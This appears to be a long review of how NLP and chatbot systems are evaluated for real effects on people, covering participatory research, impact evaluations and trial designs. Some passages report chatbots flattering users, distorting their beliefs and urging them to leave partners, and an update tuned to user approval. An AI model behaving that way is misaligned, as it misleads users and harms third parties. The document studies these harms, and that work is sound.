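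Later ratings also fail when people never discover the mistake. Sharma and colleagues used an AI classifier on more than 500,000 conversations that users of the chatbot Claude had rated. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average where users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, but well below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values, often because they already regretted it. Some had sent a message that the chatbot wrote and then complained, "it wasn't me". The low ratings are partly a result of the method, since regret was one of the signs the classifier was set up to detect. The contrast is still useful because people can regret a message once they see its effect, but they can't regret a false belief while they still hold it.

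Researchers can measure something the person already cares about. *Artificial Sweeteners* (Winecoff) recommends that developers work with users to find out what serves their long-term goals. For example, a researcher could ask a man what he hopes will happen before he opens the chatbot. If he wants to be on good terms with his sister by Christmas, the researcher could randomly assign people with a goal like his to different chatbots and check in January whether they achieved it. Because the goal is his, the researcher can find that a chatbot served him badly without telling him how to live.

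People's stated goals seem to differ from what attracts them in a conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they wanted when seeking advice, and found they valued emotional support much more from someone close to them than from an AI. But when another 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

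This is the best of the three standards for harm to users themselves, but it has problems. People have several goals, and comfort may be one of them. A chatbot might also persuade the man that his sister was never worth the trouble, in which case he would meet his current goal but not the one he stated in advance. Researchers can limit these problems by recording several goals at the start and reporting all the results, including how often people changed their minds.

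**Harm to other people should count.** The sister is an indirect stakeholder. She didn't choose the chatbot, and her brother's satisfaction doesn't show whether it treated her fairly. The objection from paternalism has little force here, because we can be concerned for her without knowing what is good for him. Her case is not unusual. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude called users' partners "narcissistic" or "toxic" and told users to leave them, after hearing only one side. Severe cases of the kinds they studied occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but such chatbots have many users.

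Harm to the other person still has to be weighed against the user's interests. If a woman leaves a violent husband with a chatbot's encouragement, he loses something, but that doesn't make the advice bad. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdicts helped Cheng and colleagues weigh the two by giving them some reason to think the user owed an apology. They had no verdicts for the real conflicts and heard from only one side. To learn what harm the chatbot's advice did to the other person, they would have had to contact someone who had never agreed to take part, about a quarrel that person may have thought was private.

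## Giving affected people a say in the research

In their experiments on flattering chatbots, Cheng and colleagues decided themselves what would count as harm, such as being less willing to apologise. Participants' responses affected the results, but participants had no say in what the experiments measured. Some supporters of human-centred NLP think affected people should also help decide what researchers build and what counts as success.

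Ziems and colleagues want users and other stakeholders to be central at every stage of an LLM's development, and the NEC researchers made participation part of their definition of human-centric research. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two reasons for involving people. The practical reason is that people who live with a problem know things about it that researchers don't, so their help should lead to a better system. The moral reason is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Evidence about whether participation improves systems can support or undermine the practical reason, but it has little bearing on the moral one.

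### What a person can change

"Participation" can mean very different amounts of influence. Sherry Arnstein arranged them as a ladder in a 1969 article on citizens' role in public decisions, and warned that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". The table shows four degrees of influence for patients at a hospital that machine-translates its discharge letters.

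| Degree | Example | What the patients can change |
|---|---|---|
| Being measured | Researchers check medical records for wrong doses | The result, through what happens to them |
| Being consulted | Researchers ask patients which of two letters is clearer | The researchers' minds, if the researchers listen |
| Working as a partner | Patients and researchers agree on what makes a letter good and how to test it | The questions, methods and criteria, but not alone |
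| Holding a veto | A patients' group can forbid the use of the system, or of patients' letters to train it | Whether the project goes ahead |

A veto is powerful, but it only lets patients reject the letters. It won't get them someone who answers the phone in their language, if that is what they really need. Delgado and colleagues' own scale therefore goes from consulting people to including them, collaborating with them and, at the top, letting them own the project. Owners decide what the project is for and how to run it.

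People also need information to have a say. Ajmani and colleagues argue that people can't really consent to something they don't understand, or have agency in something they never consented to. For example, patients can't object to software translating their letters if they don't know about it.

Helping to build a test doesn't necessarily give people much influence over it. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes campaigns by the research group Cohere for AI in which people looked for digitised exam questions from their own countries to add to multilingual test sets. The contributors influenced which questions the tests contained, but someone else had already decided to test models with exams.

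### Masakhane and African languages

Masakhane is an online community that researches machine translation for African languages. It began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning school. According to *Masakhane* (2020), one of the founders' goals was to build a community of NLP researchers that would help preserve African languages. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) reports that only five of the 2,695 affiliations listed at five major NLP conferences in 2018 were African institutions.

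Within about a year, more than 400 people from at least 20 countries had joined the group. They needed no qualifications and could change roles. Someone who joined to get school materials in their own language could learn from the group's tutorials how to train a translation model. Members voted on meeting agendas. Thirty-three of them chose the languages they cared about and built 46 benchmarks, each with a trained model, mostly for translation from English into 39 African languages. Others created new data. A group of Nigerians translated their own religious stories and undergraduate theses into Yoruba and Igbo because they wanted models to learn from texts that represented their culture.

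Most of the models had learned from religious texts, and the standard test used the same source. Eleven members, often with help from family or friends, corrected 707 machine translations of a COVID-19 survey and of TED talks, in nine languages. Nekoto and colleagues then used BLEU, here on a scale of 0 to 100, to compare the machine's version with the corrected one:

| Language | Standard test | COVID-19 survey | TED talks |
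|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin | 23.3 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Luo | 34.3 | – | 7.9 |
| Igbo | 34.9 | 11.9 | 33.7 |
| Yoruba | 38.6 | 85.9 | 49.2 |
| Swahili | 48.9 | – | 60.5 |

In six of the nine languages, the models scored lower on the new texts than on the standard test, even though the corrected translations started from the machine's wording, which tends to raise the score. Nekoto and colleagues conclude that the standard test overstated quality in every language except Yoruba, but their figures don't support this for Swahili or Shona.

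Masakhane's members made these corrections in ten days. A company could have hired speakers of these languages to do the same, but for many of the languages nobody had published a human evaluation of machine translation. The corrected survey could also be used to collect answers from real people.

Masakhane's members chose the languages and did much of the research, but their main results are about translation quality. They didn't test whether people who read the COVID-19 survey in Igbo understood it. Nekoto and colleagues present the project as an experiment in participatory research, but they had no comparison group and judged its success by the number and variety of participants, languages and publications. The project is good evidence that such a community can do research, but not that it does better research than a conventional team with the same resources.

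### Gender-fair translation into German

Savoldi and colleagues found only one participatory project among the 105 papers they reviewed on gender and machine translation. Gromann, Lardelli and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Participatory Research as a Path to Community-Informed, Gender-Fair Machine Translation*. They wanted to build a system that would translate into gender-fair German, but realised they didn't know which kind it should produce.

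In German, a male reader is usually called *Leser* and a female reader *Leserin*. Writers have proposed alternatives. *Leser\*innen* uses an asterisk to include all genders, *Lesens* leaves gender out, and *Lesernin* belongs to a new, fourth grammatical gender.

Twenty-one people met for three days to discuss the problem. Ten were professional translators, six were machine translation experts and five were queer or non-binary people, though several fitted more than one description. They worked both within these groups and in mixed ones. In one exercise they introduced characters such as Peter Pan and Pippi Longstocking in gender-fair German. Those with experience of such language found it easier to write a new text than to convert an old one, because when converting it is easy to overlook a gendered word such as *Meerjungfrau* (mermaid, literally "sea maiden").

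The participants could not agree on a single form. Of the twenty people who voted, half preferred forms that include all genders and half preferred forms that leave gender out. Three mixed groups each had to choose a strategy, and each chose a different one. "One size fails all," one participant said. Translators and machine translation experts liked the idea of a standard because it would make their work easier, but the language non-binary people use is still changing quickly.

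The participants did agree on some criteria, for example that a text should be easy to read and pronounce and shouldn't reveal anyone's gender against their will. They concluded that a translation system should let users choose the form they want. Success would then depend partly on whether the system used that form, but most translation benchmarks compare the output with one reference translation. A system that wrote "Lesens" would lose points if the reference had "Leser\*innen", even if the user had asked for "Lesens".

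The participants worked as partners on the criteria, and the organisers let them correct the written summary. But the organisers had chosen the topic and were not obliged to build what the workshop recommended. They had hoped to recruit ten queer and non-binary people but got five. The organisers had begun follow-up work on readability and sample texts but had no finished system, so nobody could yet test whether the recommendations led to translations that non-binary people liked better.

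### A health test from India

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes Samiksha, a more recent project that aims to put communities' concerns into a benchmark. The benchmark is a set of health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Three organisations built it in the summer of 2025: Microsoft Research India, the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya, which offers paid digital work to people with few opportunities.

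Five Indian civil-society groups that work on health, four of which already had chatbots, first explained in interviews what people ask about and what makes an answer good or bad. Karya then recruited and paid fifteen native speakers to write 810 questions on those topics. Two examples that are unlikely to appear on a medical exam are whether women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children, and what to do when the older women at home say a baby should be breastfed immediately after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it.

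Twenty-three speakers, including 12 who had also worked on the questions, rated answers from three LLMs. Two LLM judges rated the same answers. The judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with the human ratings. Part of the disagreement may be noise, since human ratings vary a lot and the judges gave nearly every answer a high score. The average ratings from people and judges put the three models in roughly the same order. But when comparing answers side by side, people preferred Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M, an Indian model.

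Hamna and colleagues describe the benchmark as "co-created", but they had chosen the subject, the languages and the models, and they turned the groups' advice into the final topics and criteria. The process was consultation followed by paid work, though the workers had more freedom than most crowdworkers because they could write about their own concerns and pick whichever of two answers they preferred.

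The method may miss medical errors. Hamna and colleagues wrote no model answers, partly because experts' time is expensive and partly because they thought a single correct answer would bring back the institutional bias they wanted to avoid. The workers judged accuracy by whether the information seemed trustworthy based on general knowledge. They can tell whether advice is practical for a family like theirs but may not notice a wrong dose. The team also did not compare Samiksha with a researcher-written test in the same languages, so it is unclear whether the community's questions expose more bad answers.

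### Harms that non-binary people named

Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021), in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, asked 19 non-binary people who knew something about AI what could go wrong for non-binary people. Respondents tried demonstrations of three kinds of program. One finds names in a text, another works out whom a pronoun refers to, and the third translates. For each, more than 84% could think of a bad outcome. The harms they described included these:

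- A program that screens CVs rejects someone because it doesn't recognise their chosen name as a name.
- A translated medical document uses masculine terms for a patient who could be pregnant, so nobody asks about pregnancy before prescribing a drug.
- A system that connects information about a person from different places reveals their gender identity, or the name they no longer use.
- A grading program marks the pronoun "they" as wrong when it refers to one person.

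A researcher who wrote a test without asking anyone could easily leave all of these out. The standard test of occupations that Lum and colleagues examined has one list of male words and one of female words, so a person who uses "they" or "xe" can't appear in its results.

Dev and colleagues wrote a more suitable test for BERT, an older language model. They gave it sentences such as one in which Alex goes to the hospital for "their" appointment, and checked whether it used the matching pronoun in the next sentence. BERT matched "he" 86% of the time, "she" 79% and "they" 52%, and it never matched "xe" or "ze". The test measures misgendering, which respondents mentioned for all three kinds of program. But it would not reveal the missing question about pregnancy, because that harm depends on what a clinic does with the output.

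The survey has clear limits, and Dev and colleagues acknowledge most of them. All but two respondents were white, and most lived in North America or Western Europe. The questions about the demonstrations asked what *could* happen, so the list is useful for deciding which harms to look for, but it doesn't show how common they are.

### Unpaid work and participation for show

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out that people routinely take part in machine learning, mostly without agreeing to it. They label photos to prove to a website that they are human, and their phones supply Google Maps with traffic data. Sloane and colleagues want companies to treat this as work, which means asking for consent, letting people opt out and offering to pay those who take part.

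Sloane and colleagues also warn against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses the appearance of participation to make its decisions look legitimate. For example, some cities require a public workshop before they approve a building project, and planners may hold one but ignore what residents want. The researchers still support participation, through short consultations designed for a specific setting and long-term partnerships with a budget for the extra work.

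Their concern about unpaid labour applies to some of the projects above. Hamna and colleagues paid the data workers but not the five civil-society groups, though they recognised that such groups have few resources. Dev and colleagues didn't pay their respondents, and Masakhane's evaluators were volunteers. Unpaid work isn't necessarily exploitative, since a Luo speaker may be happy to spend a weekend on a benchmark that she chose and that carries her name. Payment also doesn't guarantee influence, because a company can pay people well to rate answers and ignore everything else they say.

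Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, are more worried about who profits. Six of the seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind. The paper describes how large American companies adopted participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to make better office technology at lower cost. The workers who helped did not need to benefit. Masakhane might have a similar problem, because it publishes its data and models. A company with far more computing power could use them in its own products and keep the profits. Birhane and colleagues present this as a risk and report no case of it happening.

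They contrast Masakhane with a Māori project in New Zealand. In 2018, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. The community then exercised a veto by refusing to give the recordings to companies. Under its rules, any technology made from the data must directly benefit Māori people, and Māori people should build it.

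Refusing to share the recordings keeps them from outsiders who might have made something useful, and it can't stop a company from training a model on Māori text that it finds elsewhere. Masakhane's benchmarks are open, so a student anywhere can build on them. The better approach depends on what the speakers want and how much they trust outsiders, which is a good reason to let them decide.

### Why most projects stop at consultation

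Delgado and colleagues read 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI systems, and interviewed 12 of the researchers. Most projects only consulted people, usually once. All of them let participants influence the user interface, but just eight let them influence the underlying model, such as what information it uses. None let them decide that AI was the wrong solution.

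That last finding partly reflects how Delgado and colleagues chose the papers. If residents had persuaded a team to drop its software and hire another social worker, the team probably wouldn't have published a paper about designing an AI system. There is stronger evidence for the general pattern, since *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) notes that several reviews have found a gap between the goals of participatory machine learning and what researchers do.

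The interviewed researchers often wanted to give affected people more of a say. Those in companies had to meet management's targets. Those at universities needed to publish quickly and couldn't be sure of funding for a long relationship with a community. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but argued that this was better than nothing.

A short consultation with affected people is often better than none. If a hospital uses a system to write letters to patients, for example, two hours with patients may be enough to discover that they can't find the dose. But the consultation can be worse than nothing if the hospital then claims that patients approved the system, because anyone who objects later will have a harder time being heard.

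Some researchers have tried to give people continuing influence without taking up all their time. In one project, participants trained models to decide on their behalf where to send resources, because they couldn't vote on a hundred decisions a day. This approach suits small, repeated decisions, but would be a poor way to decide whether the project should exist. The models may also stop representing participants whose views change.

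### Whom to ask about a general-purpose model

A translation system for one hospital serves a fairly definite group of patients, but an LLM can have hundreds of millions of users and affect many other people. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), Suresh, Tseng and colleagues argue that such models have a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much any community can shape them.

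They give two reasons. The first is that a few large companies control most of these models and have little incentive to share decisions. The second is that the models are supposed to work everywhere, while people's most useful knowledge is about their own circumstances. A teacher, for example, can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in her classroom, but she has much less to go on if a company asks whether it is more important for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions.

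In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to vote on principles for a model's behaviour and to suggest their own. The company kept principles with broad support and left out controversial ones, such as those on whether the model should put the individual or the collective good first. Participants influenced the rules but had no say in what data the company used or where it sold the model.

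Suresh and colleagues propose moving participation closer to where people use the technology. They imagine a speech-recognition tool that writes notes during medical appointments. At the level of the domain, here medicine, organisations representing different groups of patients could pool recordings of their accents and dialects, and list the dangers that every such tool should be tested for. At the level of the application, a clinic's patients and staff could then decide whether they want the tool at all, and on what terms patients may refuse it. The clinic wouldn't have to repeat the work on dialects, and patients would be discussing something they understand.

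Samiksha partly fits this plan, since other organisations could use its questions to test health chatbots in the same languages. But nothing obliges a developer to act on the results. Suresh and colleagues hope that organisations in the same field will bargain together, as a journalists' union might over the use of news articles as training data. Their case studies are hypothetical, and they admit that a body representing a whole field could ignore minorities, that responsibility for harm may become unclear, and that the work requires time from people who have little to spare.

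The proposal is still the best reply to the criticisms, because it gives people a veto they can use. Patients can block the use of an LLM in consultations, even though they can't redesign it.

### Does participation find more harms than a user study?

None of these studies compares a participatory project with a well-designed user study of the same system, so none can show which approach would find more harms. Birhane and colleagues also warn that many benefits of participation, such as new skills and a sense of empowerment, develop slowly and are hard to measure.

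Two teams with equal budgets could test the effect of giving patients a say by studying the same hospital translation system. One team would plan its own interviews and observations, while the other would let patients help choose the questions and methods. Independent reviewers who didn't know which team had reported each problem could then check the problems against hospital records and further interviews, and count the confirmed ones by severity. The teams would have to repeat the study at several hospitals, because one unusually good interviewer could determine the result at a single hospital.

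Until someone does this, the evidence for the practical benefits of partnership is weaker than it may seem. Dev and colleagues' list of harms shows the value of asking affected people, but their respondents were only consulted and had no control over the survey. Mengesha and colleagues also learned about unexpected harms from Black users' diaries without giving those users any power over the research. Open questions may be enough to discover many harms that researchers hadn't thought of.

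Either method can miss harms that the people affected can't see. For example, having patients on the research team would not have exposed the bias in the American healthcare software unless the team also had data on many patients.

Partnership has a clearer advantage when people disagree about what a good result is. Gromann and colleagues could have measured precisely how often a system produced "Leser\*innen", but the number would have meant little to the half of the participants who wanted something else. Similarly, no user study could have settled whether companies should have the Māori recordings, because the question was who had the right to decide.

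## How rare studies of real-world effects are, and what they cost

Somebody has to check what happens to patients once a hospital starts sending them machine-translated letters, whether or not patients help to plan the research. NLP researchers rarely publish an impact evaluation of this kind. Reiter (2026) estimates in *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact* that about one in a thousand papers in the ACL Anthology contains one.

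### Reiter's survey

Reiter counted a paper only if it gave figures from a deployed system on a key performance indicator (KPI). A KPI is a number that matters in ordinary life or work, such as how many smokers quit or how long doctors spend on paperwork. Reiter began with the 122 papers in the industry track of EMNLP 2024, because industry tracks are for work on real applications. Ten of them (8%) had such figures.

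Reading those ten papers helped Reiter choose keywords for searching the whole archive, which held 105,850 papers in March 2025. A search of titles and abstracts for "deployed", "A/B test", "clinical trial" and two phrases for before-and-after studies returned 537 papers, of which 41 reported impact data. Four of the ten industry papers contained none of the keywords, and adding them brings the total to 45, or 0.04% of the archive.

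If the keywords missed 40% of the relevant papers everywhere, the true number would be about 68, or 0.06%. Reiter's best estimate is higher, at 0.1%, with a range from 0.05% to 0.2%, which allows for more missed papers than this check suggests. That seems reasonable, because the check is based on only ten papers, and researchers outside industry may describe their studies in different terms.

Most of the 45 papers describe their impact study only briefly. Only 14 give it at least half a page and a table or figure, and Reiter (2025) estimates that about 1 in 3,000 Anthology papers describe one properly. One team tested its address-matching software at length on stored data, then reported in a few sentences that it had cut delivery defects by 8.79% in real use. Thirty-seven of the 45 studies were A/B tests, and only one, Reiter's own, was a clinical trial. At least six of the 14 detailed studies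 concern online shopping or advertising, and two concern health.

### What the survey leaves out

Reiter excluded papers with purely qualitative results, but these can still be useful. Interviews, for example, can explain why a system has no impact to measure. In *Towards Process-Oriented, Modular, and Versatile Question Generation that Meets Educational Needs*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2022) studied how 11 university instructors write quiz questions. None of them used software that generates questions, although they wanted help. They wrote questions to fit their teaching goals and based wrong answers on their students' misconceptions, and existing systems had no information about either. A keyword search for A/B tests would not find this study, but a developer could learn more from it than from data showing only that nobody uses a system.

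The survey also leaves out systems that are not in regular production use. Reiter's *More on evaluating impact* describes an app that warned six drivers about speeding and other unsafe habits. The drivers used it for a month on real roads, but the study doesn't qualify because the app was a research prototype. By the same standard, neither Savoldi and colleagues' editing experiment nor the medical trial in which people acted out scenarios would count.

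Finally, the survey covers only the Anthology, and medical journals have published trials of language technology since at least 2008. Including those journals may not add many impact evaluations, though. Reiter mentions that Mengxuan Sun's systematic review of NLP in cancer care included medical journals and found nothing close to an impact evaluation.

The 0.1% is therefore a fair estimate of how often NLP researchers publish figures from deployed systems, but it underestimates how often they study users. The denominator also includes thousands of papers on grammar, datasets and theory that have nothing to deploy. The 8% from the industry track is more informative because those papers are supposed to be about real use.

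Reviews with looser criteria find higher shares. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, a 2026 review of 421 studies that apply NLP to students' comments on teaching, grades each study by how close it came to real use. Half the studies only showed output that might be useful. Only 49 (11.6%) had an intended user evaluate the system, and 17 (4.0%) reached the highest of the six grades.

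### Do papers say whom they are for?

Education is a useful test case because nearly every paper on NLP for education has obvious beneficiaries. In *Incentives Of EdTech*, Gaudeau, O'Driscoll and colleagues (2026) read 204 such papers from 2024 and 2025. Only 9.8% reported deploying a system, or about 11% of those that presented one. Even the papers that reported a deployment did not necessarily measure whether students learned more.

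The researchers also recorded which groups each paper mentioned and which ones took part in the research:

| Group | Papers that mention them | Papers that include them | Most common role when included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 170 | 38 (22%) | Test subjects |
| Teachers | 97 | 26 (27%) | Annotators or evaluators |
| Domain experts | 88 | 50 (57%) | Often annotators or raters |

Only two papers mentioned parents. Teachers often appear in the introduction as overworked people whose time the software will save, but they take no part in the study.

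Gaudeau and colleagues graded how involved each group was in the research. Involvement was high (helping to design and complete the research) in 32.1% of cases, middling (annotating or evaluating data without a say in the design) in 47.0%, and low (serving as test subjects) in 20.9%. The high share appears to include papers whose own authors counted as stakeholders, which inflates it.

This scale measures how much influence participants have, regardless of what the results describe. A teacher who scores an AI tutor's answers has moderate involvement, and a pupil whose reading improves over a term of using the tutor has low involvement, even though only the study of the pupil measures the tutor's effect on someone.

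In other areas, many papers don't say who is supposed to use the system. In *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?*, Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) read the abstracts and introductions of 49 highly cited papers on hate speech and labelled the purposes they stated. They classed 64.47% of the labels as vague. The most common label, given to 34 of the papers, was for detecting hateful posts without saying who will act on the result, or how. This matters to the person who wrote the post, because a false alarm removes it if the platform deletes posts automatically, but only takes a minute of a moderator's time if someone reviews each alert.

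Chamoun and colleagues write that only around 15% of the papers specify a clear practical use. But this figure is a share of the 76 labels they assigned, and a paper could have several labels. Eleven of the labels describe such a use, so the share of papers could be as high as 22%.

The team then had an LLM-based tool label 102 papers on automated fact-checking from 2023 and 2024, and compared them with 100 earlier papers that researchers had labelled by hand for *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* (2023). Most of the earlier papers had described the intended use in vague or unrealistic terms. The share that aimed to replace human fact-checkers fell from 24.0% to 3.9%, while the share that aimed to identify misleading claims for people to check rose from 36.0% to 55.9%. Changes this large are probably real. The team also reports a rise in vague purposes, but this is less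 certain because, in tests, the tool was wrong about a quarter of the time when it labelled a fact-checking paper vague. The switch from human to automatic labels could also have changed the figures.

*On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* reviews 20 papers on cultural bias and reports similar numbers for 2025. Twelve identified the direct stakeholders vaguely or not at all, and only two clearly identified the indirect ones. Sixteen were vague about how the bias would affect people's use of the technology. One person chose and coded the papers for a university course, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but researchers can't measure the harm until they have decided who might be harmed.

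### Four ways to measure an effect

Reiter illustrates the main designs with real studies.

Around 2000, Reiter and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a program that wrote advice letters to smokers, based on a questionnaire each had filled in. They randomly divided 2,553 smokers into three groups. One received the tailored letters, one received a letter that was the same for everyone, and one received only a note thanking them for taking part. Six months later, the researchers asked who had stopped smoking and checked the answers with a saliva test for traces of nicotine.

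Some smokers are keener to quit than others. If they had chosen their own letters, the keen ones might have asked for the tailored version and then quit for unrelated reasons. With groups of this size, random assignment puts about the same share of keen smokers in each, so a large difference in quitting can be attributed to the letters.

The tailored letters didn't work. The fixed letter had the highest quitting rate, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Someone who only read the two letters might easily have preferred the tailored one.

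An A/B test applies the same idea to a website. Russell and Gillespie randomly showed 88,106 visitors to an online shop customer reviews translated by either a general machine translation system or one customised for the shop. Visitors who saw the customised translations looked at more pages and put more items in their carts, and their purchase rate was 8.7% higher. If 50 in every 1,000 visitors bought something with the general system, about 54 would with the customised one. Researchers need tens of thousands of visitors to distinguish such a small difference from chance, a number that is easy for a large shop to reach but almost impossible for a university.

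**A before-and-after study** needs no control group. Francesco Moramarco measured how long 20 clinicians took to write summaries of real consultations. He then introduced software that drafted the summaries, and measured for seven months how long the same clinicians took to correct them. Correcting a draft was 9% faster than writing a summary. That would save 27 seconds on a summary that took five minutes to write, and Reiter doubts that the software paid for itself.

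This design can't exclude other causes, such as simpler cases in the later months or clinicians becoming faster anyway. Moramarco also checked 20 handwritten and 20 corrected summaries for mistakes and found slightly fewer in the corrected ones. But 20 summaries are too few to rule out rare, dangerous errors. If one in 50 summaries left out an allergy, a sample of 20 would contain no such case about two times in three.

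An observational study records what happens when a new system is used, without comparing it to an alternative. One team built software that alerts credit officers to news about companies that have borrowed money. The team classified 3,500 alerts and found that 23% contained information that was new to the officers. This shows that some alerts were useful, but it does not show whether the officers made better decisions or treated borrowers more fairly.

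### Whose interest the figure measures

A rise in purchases is good for the shop, and may also be good for shoppers if they bought more because they could now understand the reviews. But sales would also rise if the customised system made lukewarm reviews sound enthusiastic. To find out which happened, the researchers could have compared how many items people returned, or asked buyers a month later whether the product matched the reviews.

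Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Reiter argues that impact evaluations escape this law because they directly measure the KPIs "that we care about". This is true only if the people who choose the KPIs care about the right thing. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update, for example, tracked whether users liked the chatbot, not whether the advice helped them.

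An impact study can therefore observe users without serving their interests. The smoking trial is better in this respect than most A/B tests, because quitting is clearly in the smoker's interest and everyone in the trial knew that quitting was the aim. The summary software falls in between. The time saved benefits the clinicians and their employer, while only the small check for mistakes addresses the patients' interests.

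### The case for testing only the model

A developer can change a translation model and run it on a fixed test set the same day. If the score falls, the developer knows the change caused it, because the test sentences are the same as before. Other developers can repeat the test at little cost. Even Reiter credits evaluation on test sets with driving the development of speech recognition and machine translation, and it's hard to imagine that happening if every change had needed a six-month trial.

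Trials with people have few of these advantages. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running experiments on how much access to an LLM improves people's performance at a task. One complained that reviewers ask for results on another model as if the study were "a static benchmark that you can just rerun", when the team would have to recruit new participants. Another had wanted to study lawyers but could afford only law students. A third found that a model began refusing more requests after an unannounced update. If this happens during a three-month study, the early and late participants will have used different versions of the model.

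Control groups are also a problem in LLM studies because participants assigned to them can still open a chatbot at home, whereas patients who don't get an experimental drug usually can't obtain it elsewhere.

The research organisation METR had a worse version of this problem. In a trial that Reiter praises, run from February to June 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks, half of them with AI tools. They took 19% longer when they used AI, though they believed it had helped them. METR (2026) now puts the slowdown at 20%. It began a new experiment in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools, but considers the results unreliable, mainly because more programmers refused to take part rather than work without AI. The refusers are probably the people whom AI helps most, so their absence makes the tools look less useful than they are. This leaves METR with a clear result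 only for tools that have gone out of date.

The medical trial was also out of date by the time its results appeared. A developer who has to choose a model this week can't wait for a study that will cover last year's models by the time it is published.

Small trials are also bad at finding rare harms. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000. If each of the 110 people has one conversation with it, the study has only about a 10% chance of including a dangerous case. An automatic test of 100,000 conversations would find about 100, if the simulated users ask the sort of things real people ask and the program detects bad advice.

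The argument still holds with that proviso. Benchmarks also let developers reject a bad system before anyone has relied on it, whereas an impact evaluation by definition starts after deployment.

Cost is a weaker objection than time, at least for experiments short of deployment. Payments to participants in the medical trial came to only a few thousand pounds. Impact evaluation becomes expensive when researchers have to build a working product, find an organisation that will use it, and follow people for months.

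### Measuring harm without causing it

Reiter suggests that the best way to measure harm is to deploy a system and record harm-related indicators. This would be a bad first test for severe harms, because it detects them only after people have been injured. For example, researchers who suspect that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice can't randomly assign sick people to use it and see how many are injured.

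The smoking trial was acceptable because nobody knew which letter would work best, and the worst likely outcome was that a letter would do nothing. The more confident researchers are that a system is harmful, the less they can justify a trial. They may then lack the evidence they need to persuade a company to change the system.

Researchers can get around this in several imperfect ways. If people already use the harmful system, researchers can randomly give some of them a safer version and leave the rest on the existing one. The trial then exposes nobody to a new danger, though it may still have to stop early if the safer version is clearly better. Researchers can also have a professional watch every conversation, as in the Boston clinic, but then they learn only how the chatbot performs under supervision. Or they can use stand-ins, as Savoldi and colleagues did, but they will then miss the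 distress of the people affected.

Consent is hardest to obtain from people who don't use the system. Visitors to a website seldom know they are in an A/B test, but they can leave the site. A patient whose doctor is trying out an AI note-taker may not know the software exists, so she has no chance to refuse.

Releasing a system without studying it also exposes people to harm, often in much greater numbers, and nobody learns from their experience. This is a strong reason to study systems that companies will release anyway, but it doesn't justify exposing people to a system that would otherwise stay in the laboratory.

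### From automatic tests to real users

Reiter would expect impact data in some of the papers that propose a system for real use, but not in papers on theory, cognitive science or work in progress. Similarly, medical researchers run trials mainly to guide decisions about treatment, not to support a theory or an early idea. Reiter forecasts that in 2036 most evaluations of text generation will still use simpler and cheaper methods than impact evaluation.

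It makes sense to run the cheap tests first and save the expensive ones for the few systems that pass, much as Kotnis and colleagues recommend. This answers most of the case for testing only the model, since a developer who changes a model every morning can keep using a benchmark. But the developer can't treat the score as evidence that people will benefit.

In work on consultation summaries, for example, Moramarco and colleagues first had clinicians listen to mock consultations, in which an actor played the patient, and correct summaries from several models. A bad summary could harm nobody, and the study could compare the models because they all summarised the same consultations. Moramarco later put a single system into real clinics for seven months, which could show how much time a clinician saves on a normal working day.

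A gradual release can provide the last stage quite cheaply. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that companies often can't give a new product to everyone at once, so comparing people who have it with people still waiting costs little extra. The address-matching team did something like this, sending 10% of the traffic to the new software, then 50%, then all of it. If the company chooses the order at random, the comparison is as good as a trial. If it starts with its most eager customers, the comparison may be worthless, because those customers differ from the rest.

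A staged release also limits the harm, since a serious fault affects only the first 10% of users. But the company has to look for faults, and one that records only sales will extend the release as long as sales go up. The stages are also usually too short to reveal slow effects, such as students gradually ceasing to learn to write without help.

Model replacement is harder to deal with. Paskov and colleagues report a proposal that providers keep a fixed version available until a study ends, which would make the results easier to interpret but wouldn't keep them current. Reiter expects qualitative findings to become more important, partly because numbers go out of date so quickly. For example, an instructor's wish for questions that address students' misconceptions will probably outlast several generations of models, unlike a figure for how many minutes a particular model saves her.

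### Why there are so few

Many researchers and PhD students have told Reiter that they don't know how to evaluate impact because nobody taught them. This evidence is anecdotal, but Reiter's own career fits it. Two colleagues, Liesl Osman and Scott Lennox, introduced Reiter to clinical trials in the 1990s, which led to the only clinical trial the survey found in the Anthology. But lack of training can't explain why 27 of the 37 papers that reported A/B tests gave them little space, since the researchers clearly knew how to run one.

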